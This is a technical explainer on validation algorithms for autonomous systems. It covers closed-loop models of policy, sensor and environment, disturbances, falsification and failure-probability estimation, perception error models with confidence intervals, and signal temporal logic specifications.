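# Validation algorithms for autonomous systems: checking a policy against a specification with models of its environment and sensors

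## The policy, sensor, environment and specification being checked

Validation algorithms look for ways an autonomous system, such as a driverless truck, a drone or software that warns pilots of impending collisions, can fail before anyone depends on it. They work on models because road and flight tests are dangerous and expensive, and serious failures are so rare that testing may never reveal them. An engineer supplies a policy (the rule by which the system acts), models of the environment and sensors, and a specification that separates acceptable behaviour from failure. The algorithm returns examples of failure, an estimate of how often failure occurs, or a proof that failure cannot occur under stated assumptions.

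Much of the work began in aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search of simulated encounters for the most likely near misses involving prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Control theorists had long studied a controller and a physical system as one loop, and model-checking researchers had algorithms that examine every state a model can enter. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) presents the simulation-based methods in one notation and excludes proofs. *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, covers both. According to Penguin Random House, which sells the book, it starts with problem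 formulation, then covers methods that sample simulated runs, then formal methods. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows the same order.

### Four inputs and a braking robot

The policy, written π(a|o), gives the probability of action a after observation o. In many engineered policies, the same observation always leads to the same action, which then has probability 1.

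The sensor model, p(o|s), gives the probability of observation o when the world is in state s. An observation is whatever reaches the policy, which need not be raw data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop of a camera-guided vehicle as four functions. A sensor turns the state and a random draw from the surroundings into an image, a neural network turns the image into an estimate of the state, the policy turns the estimate into an action, and the dynamics turn the action into the next state. Because the policy receives the estimate, the sensor model includes both the camera and the network. If a single network turned the image directly into steering, that network would be the policy, and the sensor model would include only the camera.

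The environment model, p(s'|s,a), gives the probability that state s' follows when the system takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on s and a, so the state must include everything from the past that affects what happens next. For example, if a road stays wet for an hour, the state must include whether the road is wet.

The specification, ψ, is a formal condition on a run, which is a complete sequence of states, observations and actions. A run that violates ψ is a failure. In an aircraft example from Corso and colleagues, two planes must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Engineers usually write such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

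A very small system shows all four at work. A braking robot starts 3 cells from an edge. Its state is the number of cells left, plus a note of whether it has halted, and the specification is that it never reaches 0. The sensor has two readings, "far" and "near", with these probabilities:

| Cells from the edge | "far" | "near" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Under the policy, the robot advances when the sensor reads "far" and brakes when it reads "near". Advancing always moves the robot one cell. Braking stops it permanently with probability 0.95 and otherwise lets it slide one cell.

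### One step, and then a whole run

Joined together, the policy, the sensor and the environment form the closed-loop system, in which each action affects what the system observes next. One step consists of three random draws (the sign ~ means "drawn from"):

o ~ p(o|s), then a ~ π(a|o), then s' ~ p(s'|s,a)

The new state s' takes the place of s, and the step repeats. A run τ of T steps therefore has a probability that is simply the product of everything that had to happen:

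p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ p(oₜ|sₜ) π(aₜ|oₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), with t going from 1 to T

Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses the same product with one extra factor for disturbances, which are introduced below.

The robot's most likely run is safe. At 3 the sensor reads "far" and the robot advances. At 2 the sensor reads "near", the robot brakes, and the brakes hold. The probability of this run is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, leaving out the factors equal to 1.

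In one failing run, the robot advances from 3 to 2 as before, but at 2 the sensor wrongly reads "far" (probability 0.1), so the robot advances again. At 1 the sensor correctly reads "near" (0.99), and the robot brakes but slides over the edge (0.05). The probability of this run is 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.00495, or about one in two hundred. Other sequences also end at 0, so this is only part of the failure probability. No run lasts longer than three steps, because every step either halts the robot or brings it one cell closer to the edge.

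The multiplication assumes that a misreading at cell 2 does not make a misreading at cell 1 more likely, because p(o|s) depends only on the current cell. A real robot with mud on its lens would misread twice in a row far more often than the product implies. The modeller can correct this by adding the mud to the state, but only if they anticipate it.

### Disturbances: taking the chance out of the simulator

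As described so far, chance enters at every step, and two simulations of the same robot can end differently. Validators usually rearrange this by treating chance as an input. A disturbance is a quantity that fixes the outcome of chance in a run: a sensor error, a gust of wind, a pedestrian's decision to step off the kerb. Once someone has written down the disturbances for every step, as one long list x, nothing random remains and exactly one run follows:

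τ = f(x)

The rearrangement loses no generality, because any random transition can be written as a deterministic function of the state, the action and some numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) points out. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the simulator can draw a number p and move to the first state if p is at most 1/3 and to the second otherwise. For a bell-shaped distribution, it can apply the inverse of the cumulative distribution function to p. Most simulators already work this way internally, so the only change is to let the user supply the numbers that the random-number generator would have produced.

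For the braking robot, each step has two such numbers, u for the sensor and v for the brakes. The sensor reads "near" at cell 2 if u is at most 0.9 and at cell 1 if u is at most 0.99, and the brakes hold if v is at most 0.95. The failing run above happens, for example, when u is 0.97 at the second step and 0.40 at the third, and v is 0.98 at the third. Entering the same values again reproduces the accident, which is a great help in debugging. The effect of a disturbance depends on which cell the robot is in. For example, u = 0.97 gives a misreading at cell 2 but a correct reading at cell 1. Three steps use six numbers, so every possible list x is a point in a six-dimensional cube. The robot's failure probability is the volume of the region made up of points that lead to failure.

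The disturbances can be just as simple to state in an industrial case. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial driving system for trucks. Its x is a list of errors, one per time step, in the truck software's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. A simulator takes the list and simulates a manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck.

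The function f is well defined only if the policy stays fixed. If the policy kept learning during validation, the same x could lead to a crash in one run and a safe stop in the next, and the failure count would not describe any system that anyone could deploy. Validation therefore varies the random numbers while holding the policy fixed. Ng and Jordan used the same approach to search for a good policy, so they fixed a sample of random numbers and varied the policy instead.

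### Policies that remember

The braking robot reacts only to its latest reading, but most real systems keep some memory, such as a tracker that smooths out jumpy position estimates, a counter, or the internal state of a neural network. The formula π(a|o) has no explicit term for memory, so we add memory to the state. Let m stand for the contents of memory. At each step the policy updates m from the new observation and picks an action based on the updated m, and the state of the closed-loop system becomes the pair (s, m). Lee and colleagues model the system under test in this way, and Ng and Jordan describe adding "memory variables" to the state.

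With the policy fixed and its memory included, no choices remain. The closed-loop system is then a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone determines the probabilities for the next one. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) has this as a formal definition. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment model and sensor model for which someone still has to choose a policy.) For a policy without memory, the chain's transition probabilities come from summing over everything that can happen within a step:

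P(s'|s) = Σₒ Σₐ p(o|s) π(a|o) p(s'|s,a)

A common form of memory is a belief state: a probability for each state the world might be in, given all observations and actions so far. A filter updates the belief b by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o,

b'(s') ∝ p(o|s') × Σₛ p(s'|s,a) b(s)

where ∝ means that the results are then scaled to sum to 1. This would help the braking robot a good deal. It starts at 3 for certain, and advancing moves it exactly one cell, so after one step the sum puts all the probability on cell 2. A reading of "far" multiplies that entry by 0.1, the scaling brings it back to 1, and the belief is unchanged. A policy that brakes whenever it believes the robot is at 2 would brake there whatever the sensor read, and the failing run above could not happen.

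That improvement depends on the filter's model of the robot's motion being right. If the wheels sometimes slip and the model omits this, the belief puts high probability on the wrong state. During validation, therefore, the filter and its model count as part of the policy, and the validator runs them against a separate environment model, which may include the slipping. Memory also enlarges the chain. With 1,000 environment states and 50 possible memory contents, the chain can have 50,000 states, and a belief has infinitely many possible values because it is a list of real numbers.

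### What a validator can ask

The notation f(x) ∉ ψ means that the disturbances x produce a run that violates the specification. The indicator 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. X is the set of all disturbance lists that the models allow. Corso and colleagues define the tasks in the first three rows of this table, and Delecki and colleagues write out the failure distribution.

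| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| Is there a run that fails? (falsification) | find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ |
| Which failure is the most likely? | maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ |
| How often does the system fail? (failure probability) | P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] |
| What do the failures look like? (failure distribution) | p(τ) × 1{τ ∉ ψ} / P_fail |
| Is failure impossible? (proof) | f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in X |

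Falsification, the most modest task, searches for a failing run, also called a counterexample. Finding one proves that the modelled system can fail, but an unsuccessful search proves very little. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary simulations of the truck without a collision, then found collisions when their algorithms steered the position errors towards causing them.

The method also depends on the kind of requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, under which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually happens. One finite run can show that the robot went over the edge. No finite run can show that a vehicle will never reach its destination, since it might arrive a minute later. (A robot that brakes at cell 3 and never moves is perfectly safe under the specification above, which contains nothing about getting anywhere.)

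Lee and colleagues argue for seeking the most likely failure, rather than any failure, because in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any policy to avoid it. A search that accepts any crash may return many such cases, from which engineers learn nothing. Weighting by probability directs the search towards events that might really occur.

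What counts as "most likely" depends on how the modeller describes chance. If x consists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the robot's cube, every point is equally likely, so maximizing likelihood can't single one out. The modeller has to assign probabilities to events such as a misreading or a slide. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem because their search controlled only the seeds of a random-number generator, so they had the simulator output the probability of each resulting disturbance separately.

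The failure probability is the average of the indicator, which is the share of runs that would fail if the simulation were repeated indefinitely. It is the most important figure for certification, but it is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Delecki and colleagues note that estimating a probability near one in a billion may take billions of ordinary simulations.

The failure distribution keeps the relative likelihood of the failing runs and discards the safe ones. This matters because a system can fail in several unrelated ways, while falsification methods, as Delecki and colleagues observe, tend to converge on a single one. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats the task as Bayesian inference. The ordinary distribution of runs p(τ) is the prior, "this run failed" is the evidence, and the failure distribution is the posterior. The scaling constant is P_fail,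 but an algorithm can sample from the failure distribution without knowing it.

A proof ignores the probabilities and depends only on what X contains. The braking robot as defined cannot be proved safe, because the models allow it to fail, even if it does so in only one run in two hundred. To prove it safe, an engineer would first have to shrink X, for example by assuming that the sensor never misreads and the brakes slide at most once, and the proof would hold only as far as those assumptions do. A proof method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the models permit a failure. A sound method may still fail to certify a system that is safe.

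### Black-box and white-box access

What a validator can do also depends on how much of the system it can inspect. With white-box access, the validator can read the system's internals, as equations, code or network weights, and reason about them directly. With black-box access, it can only feed inputs in and record what comes out. The braking robot is a white box to anyone who has read its table and rules, but it would be a black box to someone who could only start it and watch where it stopped.

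Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. They note that researchers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for such techniques. Someone who has all the weights may therefore still have to treat the network as a black box. A system can also be a black box for commercial reasons. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test simulated ships assembled from different suppliers' component models, and a supplier can hide a component's design by compiling it into machine code.

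The degree of black-box access also varies. Warner and colleagues could alter the truck's observations at every time step without touching its planning software. Lee and colleagues had less access. Their version of ACAS X was a compiled program that kept hidden information between calls, so they could not save a promising moment and return to it later. But they could set the random seeds, and since the same seeds always give the same run, they returned to any moment by replaying the seeds from the start.

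A white-box method can prove that no failure exists, but it has to account for every possible execution, which quickly becomes impractical for large systems. A black-box method needs only a simulator, which can be any size, and can find failures and estimate their probability. However, Corso and colleagues point out that proving there are no failures this way could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

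### "Validation" and "verification"

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though not always consistently. NASA defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its written requirements, and validation as evidence that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. A braking robot could pass verification against the requirement "never reach cell 0" but fail validation because it doesn't deliver parcels, which is what its owner wanted it to do.

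Corso and colleagues start from nearly the same distinction. They call their subject "validation" because the methods test full system prototypes in simulated operating conditions, and they reserve "formal verification" for proofs that cover all disturbances. Falsification, the search for counterexamples, falls between the two. The algorithm is the same however it is classified, but Sitorus and colleagues observe that the verification literature often classes falsification as simulation-based verification, while the black-box literature counts it as one of the goals of safety validation.

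Peper and colleagues distinguish verification from validation differently. They verify the system using a model built from data gathered in one environment, computing a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run meets the specification. They then validate the model using data from a new environment, computing how confident one can be, at least 1 − γ, that it still covers what happens there. Together, these results guarantee with confidence 1 − γ that the system meets its specification in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. The textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues uses "validation" in the broadest sense, which includes both formal proof and simulation.

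## Building the environment model and the sensor model

The braking robot example gave the probabilities in a table. For a real system, an engineer has to produce those numbers, and any mistake in them affects every later result. Most of the difficulty is in modeling the sensor, because nobody can write a formula for what a neural network will report when a camera points at a wet road.

### Probabilities or bounded sets

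A probabilistic model gives the probabilities p(s'|s,a) and p(o|s), as the braking robot's model does, while a bounded-set model gives only the possible next states and observations. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a verification tool that uses sets for scenarios with several cars or drones. Its sensor model returns every observation that the noise could produce, and a car may change lane if at least one of those observations would permit it.

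Whether to model the environment and sensors with probabilities or with sets of possible values depends on what the validator wants to know. Estimating a failure rate requires probabilities, because a set doesn't include how likely each outcome is. Sets are needed to prove that a failure can't happen. Gaussian error, for example, has no maximum, so under a model that includes it, almost every accident has some small probability.

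Suppose an engineer models the braking robot with both readings possible at cell 2, only "near" possible at cell 1, and brakes that always hold. In the worst case, the robot misreads at cell 2, advances to cell 1, reads correctly and stops. The robot is provably safe only if the sensor never misreads at cell 1, but according to the robot's table, it misreads there one time in a hundred.

A validator who uses probabilities relies on every one being right, including those for rare events, where data are scarcest, and usually also assumes that steps are independent. Specifying a set of possible values instead avoids the need to know how often each value occurs. The set also covers every pattern of errors over time, because any sequence of allowed values counts as possible. However, the validator must assume that nothing outside the set ever happens. Widening the set makes this assumption safer,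 but a very wide set makes every system look dangerous.

### Environment models: equations, encounters and learned simulators

Where the physics is well understood, the environment model is an equation plus a term for whatever the equation leaves out. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, work with a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. Its state is the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and with a braking command u between 0 and 1, each step of 0.05 seconds gives

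d' = d − 0.05 v

v' = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

The general formulation adds a perturbation, which is set to zero for this car. Drawing the perturbation from a distribution would give a transition distribution p(s'|s,a), and letting it take any value in a box would give a set of possible next states. On a real car, the perturbation would have to account for worn tyres, a heavy load and a slope.

No equation describes a pilot or a pedestrian, so modellers fit models of their behaviour to recordings. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the encounter models used to test ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system from the previous section. The modellers searched nine months of radar tracks, covering much of the continental United States, for moments when two aircraft came close. They extracted variables such as speed and turn rate and fitted a joint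 distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the variables are correlated. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic traffic.

These models often consist of two Bayesian networks, which are graphs of which variables depend on which. One network supplies the starting situation. The other gives the distribution of each variable at the next time step given the current values, and the simulator applies it repeatedly to produce an encounter. When air traffic control is directing the aircraft, the model generates both tracks together because a controller's instructions affect both. For aircraft flying by sight with no coordination, it generates the tracks independently.

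An encounter model covers only what the recordings cover. According to *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021), the radar-based model stops at 500 feet above the ground because ground radar locates low aircraft too poorly, so it cannot be used to test a delivery drone at 200 feet. Katz and colleagues say that modellers must rely on expert knowledge for aircraft too new to have any records.

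ACAS X also contains a simpler model, which its designers used to compute the policy. In this model, other aircraft accelerate at random, following a bell curve, and the pilot's response delay follows a geometric distribution (the same chance of responding at every step). The model counts as part of the policy, like the braking robot's filter, so the validator tests it against the separate encounter model.

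A cruder approach is to count how often each situation arises in testing. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse vehicle's surroundings by four yes-or-no facts, which give 16 possible situations: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present. In the paper's example, a vehicle in an empty aisle has a 0.85 probability of staying in the same situation, 0.05 of encountering another robot, 0.03 of encountering a person, 0.06 of going through a door and 0.01 of failing. These numbers come from tests of the whole vehicle, so they describe the policy and the warehouse together, and a software update would make them out of date. The model also omits situations that never arise in testing, and Proma and colleagues acknowledge that these may include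 rare, dangerous ones.

The newest option is a learned simulator, or world model, which is a neural network that generates the next observation from the current observation and an action. It can replace both the environment and the sensor. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a robot's policy starts from one real observation and then acts entirely on generated images and touch signals.

The same system can also train policies, which complicates validation. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy trained in a learned environment may exploit the simulator's errors instead of learning a skill that works on a real robot. A second survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), concludes that a model that trained a policy cannot by itself certify it, because training optimized the policy against the same errors that an audit has to find. A validator therefore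 needs real runs or a separately built model.

### Five ways to model a camera and its network

A camera has no simple p(o|s) because the state leaves out most of what determines the picture. In the braking benchmark, the state has two numbers, while even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072. The same distance and speed give different pictures at noon, at dusk and in rain. Computing p(o|s) exactly would require averaging over all these conditions, weighted by how often they occur, and then passing every picture through the network.

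The simplest sensor model adds noise directly to the true state, without generating an image: ô = s + ε, where ô is the network's estimate and ε is a random error. To fit the distribution of ε, an engineer needs recordings in which a more accurate instrument supplies the true state. Since a network can also miss an object altogether, *CoPEM* (2022) combines the probability that the network detects the object with a distribution of the error if it does. The area straight ahead and areas further off can each have their own probability and error distribution. Such models require little computation. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports replacing a laser-ranging detector with a trained error model in CARLA, a driving simulator. The replacement missed objects much as the real detector did, but required less computation.

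An additive noise model captures only the influences on sensor error that the modeller includes as conditions. *PEM* (2023) lists the main influences as the object's position, its properties (including colour and material), whether something hides it, and how the scene changes over time. A normal distribution can also make large errors far too improbable. With a standard deviation of half a metre, it gives an error of 3 metres or more a probability of about two in a billion, but a network that mistakes a lorry for a bridge can be wrong by 50 metres.

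An engineer who wants a proof can replace the curve with a bound, |ô − s| ≤ e. This requires no error distribution, but the maximum error is hard to obtain from data. Akinwande and colleagues report average distance errors of 0.38 metres for one perception network and 0.17 metres for a larger one, but neither average limits the error on the worst frame. In practice, an engineer picks e and measures error coverage, the share of errors on new data that fall within the bound. Even if all of 300 independent errors fall within it, the true share outside could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. The bound also omits how often errors of each size occur, so it cannot yield a failure rate, and it has no natural way to represent an object that the network fails to detect.

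If the sensor's output is a category, such as "far" or "near", the engineer can divide the states into bins and count the misreadings in each. Suppose someone places the braking robot at cell 2 a hundred times and the sensor wrongly reads "far" ten times, then repeats this at cell 1 and gets one wrong reading. The rates are 0.1 and 0.01, as in the robot's table. The method needs labelled readings in every bin and gives p(o|s) in the form a simulation needs. But the resulting rates don't show how uncertain they are, even when one is based on a single misreading.

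The remedy is to replace each rate in the table with a confidence interval. Clopper and Pearson's exact method finds the true rates that are compatible with the count. For ten misses in 100, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which ten or fewer misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which ten or more would have that probability.

| Cell | Misses in 100 readings | 95% interval | 97.5% interval |
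|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 4.4% to 18.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.01% to 6.2% |

The last column is for 95% confidence in both intervals at once. Each interval may then be wrong with probability 2.5%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum, 5%. With 100 bins, each interval would need 99.95% confidence.

At cell 1, the last place where the robot can brake, the upper end of the 95% interval is more than 200 times the lower end. Only more data will narrow it. Ten misses in 1,000 readings, for example, would give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. With these intervals, the closed-loop system becomes an interval Markov chain, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. A later section computes the robot's failure probability from this chain.

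### Conservative perception models

Binning creates another error when the true state is continuous. If a bin runs from 30 to 40 metres, the confidence interval is for the average detection rate in the bin, but the rate for a car at 39 metres may be much lower. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, correct for both errors. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, dividing the permitted error probability among the bins as above. Then they fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance, to all the data. They measure how much the curve changes across each bin and extend the bin's interval by that amount at both ends.

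Their artificial test detector shows the trade-off. It detects the obstacle at x metres with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

Between 30 and 40 metres, this falls from 62% to 38%, so the interval grows by about 24 percentage points at each end. For a bin from 34.5 to 35.5 metres, it grows by only about 2.5 points. But if the readings are evenly spread, the narrower bin has a tenth as many as the wider one, which widens the confidence interval itself.

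For a more realistic test, they used a car in CARLA with the object detector YOLO11 and an emergency brake. To build the sensor model, they drove the car towards a parked car 500 times at a steady 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 labelled readings. In 500 separate runs with the brake active, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

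The full method's predicted range contained this measured range at every bin width. Without the extension for change inside a bin, the predicted range contained it only when the bins were small, and the range predicted from a table of plain rates never contained it. Cleaveland and colleagues also tried the logistic curve's confidence intervals in place of the bins. These worked almost perfectly on the artificial detector, which was logistic by design, but failed on YOLO11 when the bins were narrow.

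The experiment could check the prediction because crashes were so common. If the brake failed once in a million runs, 500 runs would almost certainly contain no crash and would be little help in checking the predicted range. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if the fitted curve captures the largest change inside each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their two cases and leave the theory to future work. When the bins are wide, the predicted range also becomes very conservative.

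### Image generators in front of the network

All the constructions so far leave out the image. A sensor model can instead generate one with a network g(s, z), which takes the state s and some extra numbers z, called latents, and produces an image for the real perception network to process. Validation then includes the perception network's actual mistakes, even those that a table would leave out. This approach needs a large set of images with known states and, for a proof, a generator simple enough to analyse.

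Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Researchers used a GAN to replace the camera in a proof about a taxiing aircraft. A GAN's latents are random numbers with no physical meaning, so engineers have no principled way to choose their range. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, found that ranges taken from training admit far more images than the camera ever produces, which makes proofs loose. They removed the latents, so that each state gives exactly one image. This makes analysis easier, but the model cannot represent changes in lighting.

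Akinwande and colleagues used a few latents and tied each to a physical quantity that describes, for example, the light or weather. A box of latent values then corresponds to a stated range of conditions. They trained the generator on simulated images and compared it with GANs on held-out images. In the table, "pixel error" is the root mean square difference, and "structural similarity" is a score that reaches 1 for identical images.

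| Task and generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing, world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Colour braking, GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour braking, world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world model's small size matters because the verifier has to reason about every layer. The colour GAN's verification problem did not fit in the graphics processor's memory. With the world model instead, the verifier settled over 80% of the 10,000 starting regions, proving 4,677 safe and finding a failure in 3,498. The experiments used a perception network of a type that is easier to verify than the benchmark's original.

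These results hold for the generated camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. Their "real" images also came from a simulator. The light stayed fixed throughout each training run, but the verifier lets it change freely at every step, twenty times a second. A proof that allows these changes also covers constant light, though the verifier may raise false alarms. Anyone using the generator to estimate a failure rate should draw slow conditions such as weather once per run.

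### Checking a model on held-out data

The US National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* defines model validation as assessing whether a quantity of interest in the physical system lies within some tolerance of the prediction, with the tolerance set by the model's intended use. For the braking robot, the obvious quantity is the misreading rate near the edge. If the rate at cell 2 is 10%, 100 new independent readings will contain between 5 and 16 misreadings about 95% of the time. A count of 25 would be strong evidence against the table.

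The new readings should come from different runs, and preferably different days. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if an engineer splits frames at random into a fitting set and a test set, the test set will contain near-duplicates of frames used to fit the model, and the test will overstate how good the model is.

Image accuracy alone is a poor guide to how closely an image generator's simulated runs will match real ones. Geng and colleagues trained one version of their generator to match pixels, with extra weight on those that matter to the policy, and a second version to also make the policy choose the same action as it would on the real image. In a task where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the second version's images were slightly less accurate, but the average action error fell from 0.248 to 0.018, and the average gap between simulated and real runs fell from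 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. When they gave matching actions far more weight, the images became several times less accurate, but the simulated runs stayed close to the real ones. A generator trained this way is fitted to one policy rather than to the camera, so it must be checked again for each new policy.

The most direct test compares complete runs. *Physical Canvas* compares a policy's success rate in generated runs with its rate on the real robot, using the same success criteria. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* recommends checking whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as reality. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but a simulator could rank them perfectly and still give failure rates ten times too low.

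### Errors in successive frames

The causes of errors in video, such as mud on the braking robot's lens, usually last longer than one frame, so successive errors are seldom independent. *The missing link* (2021), which builds a safety argument for a car's perception system, treats errors from rain or snow as independent once the model includes whether it is raining or snowing. It contrasts these with errors caused by an oncoming car's badly reflecting paintwork, which persist in every frame where that car appears. Katz and colleagues note that in aircraft surveillance, errors in the estimated bearing of another aircraft are also correlated over time.

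If the cause of the errors is unknown, the modeller can add the last error to the state instead, and make the next error depend on it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames overall, but 60% of those that follow a miss. The probability of missing three given frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%. If the frames were independent, it would be 0.1%. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models that learn this dependence from recordings, and reports that non-linear models describe camera errors more accurately than linear ones. In simulated car-following, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the share of frames in which the other vehicle was detected stopped helping above about 75%, while the length of the periods without a detection had a much stronger effect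 on collisions.

A simple way to test whether the braking robot's sensor errors at cells 2 and 1 are independent is to drive it by hand through both cells a thousand times and count how often the sensor misreads at both. If the errors are independent, the expected count is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1. A count of eight would show that the two errors share a cause.

Dependence also makes the confidence intervals unreliable, because Clopper and Pearson's method assumes the readings are independent. Suppose the robot's 100 readings at cell 2 came from ten visits of ten frames each, and all ten misses came from one visit, when the lens was muddy. The evidence is then closer to one miss in ten trials, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 44.5%, than to ten misses in 100, which gives 4.9% to 17.6%. The 181,000 readings in the CARLA experiment came from 500 approaches to the same parked car, about 360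 readings each. If frames from one approach tend to fail together, intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow.

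## Writing the specification and scoring a run against it

With the models built, the next step is to write the specification, which usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language. "The aircraft never come too close", for example, leaves open which distance matters and how small it may get. In the example from Corso and colleagues, the limits are 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If d_h and d_v are the two separations in feet, the requirement that they never fall below both limits at once becomes

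□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". If an engineer wrote "or" in place of "and", two aircraft at the same altitude would violate the formula even if they were fifty miles apart.

Engineers have traditionally done this translation by hand. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current language models translate most requirements correctly within a few attempts but keep failing on some.

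### Signal temporal logic

The formula is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. In his thesis, Nickovic used it to check simulations of circuits that mix analog and digital parts, because formal proofs about such circuits were difficult.

The smallest STL formula is an atomic condition, which compares a number computed from the current state with a constant. For the braking robot, n > 0 means at least one cell is left before the edge. Some harms, such as a misleading answer from a chatbot, are hard to reduce to numbers, so validators may ask another AI model to judge them. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine conditions at a single moment, and "not" (¬) negates one. "If φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it holds whenever φ is false.

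The remaining operators look ahead in time:

- □[a,b] φ, "always", means that φ holds at every moment from a to b, counting from now.
- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually", means that φ holds at one or more of those moments.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until", means that ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds from now until then.

Without a window, an operator covers the rest of the run. Operators can be nested. For example, □(near → ◇[0,1] halted) means that whenever the robot's sensor reads "near", the robot halts within one step. The order of the operators matters, because □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring, while ◇□φ means that φ eventually becomes permanent.

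### Deadlines

A finite run can show that a system violates a safety property, but not that it violates a liveness property, such as eventually reaching a goal. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. Corso and colleagues give the example ◇[0,100](d_goal < 10), which requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. If the vehicle hasn't done so by then, it has failed, whatever it does later.

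The run has to be long enough for the formula. Nested windows add up, so □[0,30] ◇[0,5] φ needs 35 seconds of data. If a recording is shorter, the software has to fill in the missing data. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) lets the user repeat the last value or insert a large negative number, and this choice can decide whether the run passes. Simulation can never confirm an "always" with no end, since a safe 60-second encounter doesn't rule out a later violation.

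### Robustness: how close a run came to failing

Robustness measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Two aircraft that pass a mile apart therefore score higher than two that clear the limit by a foot, while a pass-or-fail verdict treats both runs the same. Search algorithms find failures by looking for runs with lower robustness. Tools such as RTAMT, which Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) describe, compute robustness from recorded runs.

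The definition is recursive: the score of a formula comes from the scores of its parts.

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
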